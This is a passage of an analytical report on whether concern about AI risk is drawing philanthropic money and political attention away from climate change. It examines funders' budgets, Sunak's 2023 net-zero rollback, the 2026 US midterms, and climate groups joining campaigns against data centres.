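The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from the "newly converted". A climate funder that had switched to AI safety would count as newly converted, so this is good evidence against a large shift of money from climate to AI safety before the summer of 2026. It doesn't cover the months since September. That month, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million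 to AI safety over three to seven years, but his foundation had been funding the field since 2023.

Announcements aren't a reliable guide to what donors give either. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the money doesn't seem to have materialised, and the claim no longer appears on the fund's website.

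### Bill Gates's climate memo

Bill Gates is the best-known case of a donor who seemed to turn away from climate. Gates (2025) rejected the "doomsday view" of climate change in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo published in October 2025, shortly before the United Nations climate conference in Brazil. He also asked whether donors were spending climate money on the right things. Worland (2025) wrote in Time that the memo had "ignited a firestorm". Blaze Media, in the headline quoted earlier, said Gates was giving up on climate as AI took the throne.

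Gates's own reasons were about poverty and disease. Rich countries were cutting their aid budgets, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, faced five years with 25 per cent less money than in the previous five. He estimated that health problems related to poverty kill about 8 million people a year, and thought donors should deal with disease and extreme weather in proportion to the suffering each causes. In his account, spending on climate was crowding out spending on health.

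He wanted more money for vaccines, for better crops and farming, and for inventions that make clean energy as cheap as fossil fuels. He said he was putting more of his own money into clean technology. None of this was for AI safety, and he didn't discuss AI catastrophe in the memo. He described AI as a tool that advises farmers, helps health workers carry out ultrasound scans, and speeds up research on vaccines and energy.

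If AI influenced Gates's memo, it did so by making him more hopeful about clean energy. He cited AI's acceleration of energy research as one reason he was confident that clean technologies would be ready to spread within ten years. This was a small part of his argument, and he used it to call for more investment in those technologies.

### Funders who compare causes

A switch from climate to AI should be easiest to see among effective altruists, who compare causes openly because they try to do the most good with each dollar. Coefficient Giving is the largest such funder. By the overview's count, about 12 per cent of the $2.8 billion it had given since 2017 had gone to AI safety. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all causes. Manifund's figure of $409 million for AI would put AI's share at about 40 per cent, though Manifund's broader definition accounts for some of the increase.

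Coefficient's giving to causes other than AI rose from an average of about $350 million a year, out of a total of roughly $400 million, to roughly $600 million in 2025. The total budget grew enough that AI could take a much larger share without reducing funding for the rest. Climate may still have lost funding within the rest. *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) names Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, among the funders of ClimateWorks, and a cut to a grant of that kind wouldn't show in these totals.

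The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, has moved slightly from AI towards climate. It gave 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In 2026 it added a climate change round of $2–4 million alongside a main round of about $63 million.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has kept its climate budget level. Its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes about $40 million of climate grants in 2025 and plans for at least as much in 2026. More than half of the 2025 money was a single grant of $22.8 million to build up conservative environmental groups in the United States. The fund would struggle to plan for the same amount again if its donors were leaving for AI.

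Longview Philanthropy's effect on climate giving is harder to judge. It advises wealthy donors and directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its total for the year before, and it has aimed for $200 million in 2026. The funds it advertises cover AI and nuclear weapons, so it has no climate fund to cut. But a client who would otherwise have endowed a climate institute could give to AI instead on Longview's advice, and outsiders would not know that climate work had lost a donation.

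### Small donors and foundations

If Deryugina and Marx are right about poorer households, small donors are the most likely to have a fixed budget for giving. They are also the donors AI safety funders ask least. Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year, and Coefficient is looking for partners who give more than $250,000.

Two of the funders on Manifund's list that take small gifts, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund, together expect to hand out about $12 million in 2026. Individuals gave at least $5.7 billion to climate causes in 2024, calculated by subtracting foundations' grants from all climate giving. If the whole $12 million had come from that money, individuals' climate giving would have fallen by about 0.2 per cent. These figures exclude direct donations to AI safety groups, but those would have to be dozens of times larger than $12 million to make a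 visible difference.

Displacement could do the most damage at foundations, because they have large climate budgets and limited room to expand them. The known cases so far are tiny. The Packard Foundation, a long-standing climate funder, lists two grants on its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page for meetings between scientists on AI safety, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. It filed the first under special initiatives and the second under democracy and rights, so neither seems to have come from its climate programme. Nearly 1,000 foundations have signed up to a movement for climate action, according to Philea's *Philanthropy For Climate* (2026), although signing takes much less commitment than making a grant.

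### New fortunes

The largest donations are still to come, from people who got rich from AI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will commit 5 per cent of its shares, which could be worth around $70 billion, to a new public benefit fund. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

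Hardly any of this wealth existed five years ago, so giving it to AI safety doesn't reduce climate groups' current income. But earlier technology fortunes did pay for climate work. The family of John Doerr, an early investor in Google and Amazon, gave $1 billion in 2022 for climate research at Stanford. If fear of AI leads the next generation of technology billionaires to pass over gifts like that one, climate work will miss out on money it would otherwise have received, and donation totals won't show the loss.

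The amounts are large enough to affect climate funding. A $70 billion fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would give $3.5 billion, over half of what all foundations gave to cut emissions in 2024. If a tenth of the $3.5 billion went to the climate, foundations' climate giving would rise by about 6 per cent.

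## Whether AI risk uses up political time and support that climate policy needs

A minister who spends a week preparing for an AI summit can't spend that week on a climate bill, though without the summit the week might have gone to taxes or hospitals instead. Political capital includes this kind of time, as well as the goodwill, votes and campaigning effort that politicians and movements can use for their causes.

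Clear evidence that AI risk takes political time or support from climate policy would be a legislature giving a climate bill's slot to an AI bill, a leader missing a climate summit to work on AI, or a campaign group moving staff and volunteers from climate to AI. AI would also have to be the reason for the change, since a climate bill can fail in a year of headlines about AI simply because it never had the votes. Knowing which change came first and what reasons people gave at the time helps to identify the cause.

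### Britain in the autumn of 2023

On 20 September 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, weakened several policies for reaching net zero emissions by 2050. He delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, exempted about a fifth of households from the phase-out of gas boilers, and scrapped stricter energy-efficiency rules for landlords. Six weeks later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) lists 10 Downing Street among the places where people were discussing existential risk from AI before the summit.

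Sunak's stated reasons had nothing to do with AI. He said the old plans would cost families too much, and that the public would turn against net zero if politicians weren't honest about the price. Many commentators also pointed to a by-election that July, in which his party narrowly held a London seat after campaigning against a charge on older, more polluting cars.

Sunak had announced the AI summit in June, before the by-election and the speech, so the order of events doesn't rule out displacement. But it is hard to see how the summit could have displaced climate policy, because delaying a ban on petrol cars doesn't free any money for a summit, and separate government departments handled AI and net zero. In the same speech, Sunak also increased the grant for households that replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, from £5,000 to £7,500.

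It is more plausible that AI took up his own time. He missed the United Nations General Assembly that September, which included a climate summit on the day of his speech, and Downing Street blamed a busy schedule. But he had been reluctant to attend climate meetings before. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Downing Street said he would miss that year's climate conference in Egypt because of work on the budget, and he went only after an outcry. He also attended the next one, in Dubai, a month after the AI summit at Bletchley Park.

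The AI summit and Sunak's decision probably just coincided, since voters' anger about costs is enough to explain the decision. A government might care less about leading the world on climate once it can lead on AI, and Sunak clearly wanted the summit to raise Britain's standing, two years after the country hosted the Glasgow climate conference. But it is speculation that this influenced his decision.

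### American Democrats went quiet on climate before AI mattered

At first, the American midterm elections of November 2026 look more like a case of AI displacing climate change. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, said that AI was newly prominent and that candidates of both parties had campaigned on it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, although Harder (2026) reported in *Democrats' blue wave leaves climate behind* that they had barely mentioned climate change, which had been a centrepiece of their campaigns for years.

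The silence began earlier, however. Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced ‘Climate Hushing’* analysed press releases from members of Congress. Democrats mentioned climate change often while Joe Biden was president, especially during the Glasgow conference in November 2021 and in August 2022, when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, its largest investment in clean energy and emissions cuts. Their mentions of it have fallen sharply since 2025.

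Harder dates the shift to the 2024 presidential election, when even climate groups began to play down climate change in their political advertising. Kamala Harris had cast the deciding vote for the Inflation Reduction Act, but she didn't mention climate change in her stump speech, as The New York Review of Books noted. AI can't have been the reason. It affected almost nobody's vote in 2024, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

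Harris's defeat persuaded more Democrats to keep quiet about climate change. In September 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a centrist think tank, advised them not to talk about it at all. Then the war with Iran raised oil prices, and Democrats focused on the cost of energy. New York Governor Kathy Hochul pushed to weaken parts of her state's climate law because of rising costs. In his campaign, Senator Ed Markey played down the Green New Deal, a 2019 plan he co-wrote to remake the economy around clean energy.

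Some of the fall in how much Democrats talk about climate change is a change of vocabulary. Featherstone (2026), in *Climate Change Is on the Ballot*, thought it was fair to accuse them of silence, but saw them finding subtle ways to connect the environment with household costs. Inside Climate News found that they had also used fewer terms linked to clean energy, so new wording can't account for all of the fall.

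Three people who follow these campaigns describe something like a limited supply of attention, with the economy or President Trump as climate's main competitor. Matt Burgess, an economist who studies climate policy, told Inside Climate News that Democrats were fighting Trump on so many fronts that fewer press releases had room for climate. Bryan Bennett, a Democratic consultant, told Grist that deciding how to talk about the economy takes attention from "basically every other issue". Danielle Deiseroth, Searchlight's chief of staff, used the phrase "crowding out", but she feared that mentioning climate change would weaken the message about energy bills.

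Attention to AI may have further reduced how often Democrats mentioned climate in 2026. Researchers could test this with the public archive of press releases that Inside Climate News used, by checking whether the Democrats who wrote most about AI cut their mentions of climate more than colleagues from similar districts did.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls on AI's importance in the midterms gave very different results, depending on the question. Hashim and colleagues report the first three results in the table, and Gage (2026) reports the last in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy.

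| Poll | Question | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national | Most important issue for your vote | Under 0.5% |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states | Most important issue for your vote | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |

The first three questions measure how people rank issues, so they give an upper limit on how much support AI could have taken from climate change as a top priority. Even if everyone who chose AI in the national Times/Siena poll would otherwise have chosen climate change, climate change lost less than half a percentage point. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, it lost at most three points.

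Voters in the exit poll could call several issues major factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters chose other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, than chose AI. So the 56 per cent figure for AI doesn't mean that it displaced other issues, though it does explain why candidates thought AI was worth mentioning.

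Candidates' advertising is harder to dismiss as evidence of crowding out, because a 30-second advertisement about AI leaves no time for another subject. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending. The party's House campaign committee suggested messages about AI or data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. But climate groups had already moved away from climate change as a subject two years earlier, so many of these advertisements may have replaced others about crime or taxes.

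Very little of this campaigning was about catastrophe. WilmerHale names job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as the main concerns. Hashim and colleagues found an advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction, but they thought AI mattered mainly because it added to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. After the vote, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

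Gage counts $44.4 million of spending by political action committees that want stricter rules for AI, and some of their donors might otherwise have funded climate campaigns. But if a committee helps elect a candidate who supports both AI regulation and climate laws, the climate movement gains a vote in Congress without paying for it.

### Time in the new Congress

The election may matter more for what Congress does next. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January 2027, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for legislation on AI systems and data centres. Hashim expects a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing to pass within a few months.

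Climate legislation has competed with another issue for Congress's time before. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, but the Senate spent much of the following year on health care, and its leaders abandoned the climate bill in July 2010. They also lacked the votes to pass it, so health care may not have been decisive. Still, the episode shows what displacement would look like, with a serious climate bill waiting while lawmakers spend their time on another cause.

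No comparable bill is waiting now. The closest is a proposal to speed up permits for all kinds of energy projects, which Harder says may or may not have a significant effect on the climate. In October, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) warned that limited floor time would help decide which deals, including one on permits, were delayed until 2027. It also listed government funding, defence and the extension of essential programmes as end-of-year business.

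A major climate bill would also have to get past Trump, who has withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if everyone votes. An AI bill would face the same obstacle, but Hashim thinks Trump might sign one. If he's right, time spent on AI in 2027 will do very little harm to climate policy, because Congress could hardly have used that time to pass a climate law.

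The risk will be greater if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. A new president can usually push only one or two major bills through Congress in the first year, and by then AI might take priority over climate. Until then, energy prices seem more likely than AI to displace climate. Harder reports that Democrats will probably not revive a House committee on the climate crisis, and that a modern version might focus on energy affordability instead.

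### A shared campaign against data centres

Climate and AI campaigners don't always have to compete for political time and support, because both can campaign against data centres. In December 2025, more than 230 organisations signed a letter asking Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centres. *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), published by Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that organised the letter, emphasised energy use, water use and sharply rising utility bills. The letter also quoted an AI executive's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

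By June 2026 the number of signatories had more than doubled. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, and groups that work on finance and democracy among them. It also announces a new national coalition to lead the campaign.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much the same pause but gave a different main reason. His office's March 2026 *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". At the launch, Sanders called AI an existential threat to the human race, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. The bill also calls for safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI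 data center moratorium* described it as unlikely to advance.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) states that construction could resume only after Congress had passed a law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. The bill is at least partly a climate bill, because it would stop some of the fastest-growing sources of electricity demand and makes environmental rules a condition for lifting the ban. It therefore isn't clear evidence that Ocasio-Cortez, who was Markey's partner on the Green New Deal, has moved from climate to AI.

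The campaign has been most successful locally. Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

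People may have voted for these measures because of noise or their electricity bills. Voters could support them for different reasons, and neither cause had to give up anything for the other. An AP-NORC poll had already found that Americans were nearly twice as likely to expect AI to hurt the environment as to help it, so climate groups had a receptive audience.

A ban on building data centres doesn't guarantee lower emissions. If a company builds the same data centre in another country with a dirtier grid, emissions could be higher than without the ban. Politicians would then have put real effort into a measure that did little to help the climate or reduce AI risk.

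### Has AI replaced other climate work?

Several climate organisations have taken up AI since 2025, but they have focused mostly on its power stations and electricity bills rather than the danger of losing control of it. Climate Power, an advocacy group that spent heavily on the midterms, promoted an exit poll in which battleground voters favoured Democrats over Republicans on AI data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). Covering Climate Now's *Climate on the Ballot 2026* (2026), a guide for journalists, named data centres as a top election issue and argued that climate was essential to that issue.

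These groups seem to use data centres to keep talking about the climate when candidates won't. Food & Water Watch filed both of its announcements under "Climate and Energy". A campaigner who once fought a gas pipeline and now fights a gas plant for a data centre is doing much the same job, even if the new campaign is labelled "AI".

How much effort this takes is less clear. Signing a letter is almost no work, so the 520 signatures don't show that the groups have changed their priorities. Writing policy takes more work. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* (2025), part of a toolkit for opponents of data centres, credits three people from the Climate Justice Alliance with significant contributions and thanks staff from several environmental groups. The time they spent on it could have gone to other climate work. As with newsrooms, we would need to count each group's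 staff and campaigns before and after 2025 to know whether work on AI has replaced other climate work.

*The Climate Hushing Is Coming from Inside the House*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, argues that concern about AI is already replacing concern about climate change. The journal belongs to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems and has long criticised the climate movement. The essay predicts that AI will increasingly eclipse climate change, even among environmentalists, and become the central anxiety that progressives had hoped climate change would be. According to the essay, many activists who opposed fossil fuels have already shifted to opposing data centres.

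The essay doesn't count these activists. Its most concrete example of a climate group that changed subject is the Sunrise Movement, a youth group it describes as now almost entirely focused on solidarity with Palestine, which is unrelated to AI. The example is still a reason to take the prediction seriously, because if one group can shift its attention to a war, another could shift to AI, especially if its members come to believe that AI might kill them within a decade. The essay lists data centres as one of the subjects that climate advocates now discuss more than emissions targets, along with Gaza and energy prices.

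The essay also mixes competition for attention with the conflict Naomi Klein described, in which AI's demand for power can itself weaken climate commitments. By its account, new data centres run overwhelmingly on natural gas, which the plans behind the Inflation Reduction Act didn't allow for. The writer is still fairly optimistic, because AI companies might also pay for a lot of new low-carbon energy.

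The coalition could split if one group's demands were met without the other's. If a company offered to run a data centre entirely on new wind and nuclear power, people who joined the campaign because of emissions would have a good reason to accept. People who fear superintelligence would not, because clean electricity doesn't make a dangerous AI safer. Congress could also divide them by requiring strict safety tests for AI without regulating the gas plants.

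A climate group would be putting concern about AI ahead of its climate goals if it rejected a clean data centre purely because it feared AI, or if it accepted AI safety tests as a victory and stopped fighting gas plants. So far the coalition has mostly asked for a halt to construction, which suits all its members, so none has had to choose between the two causes.
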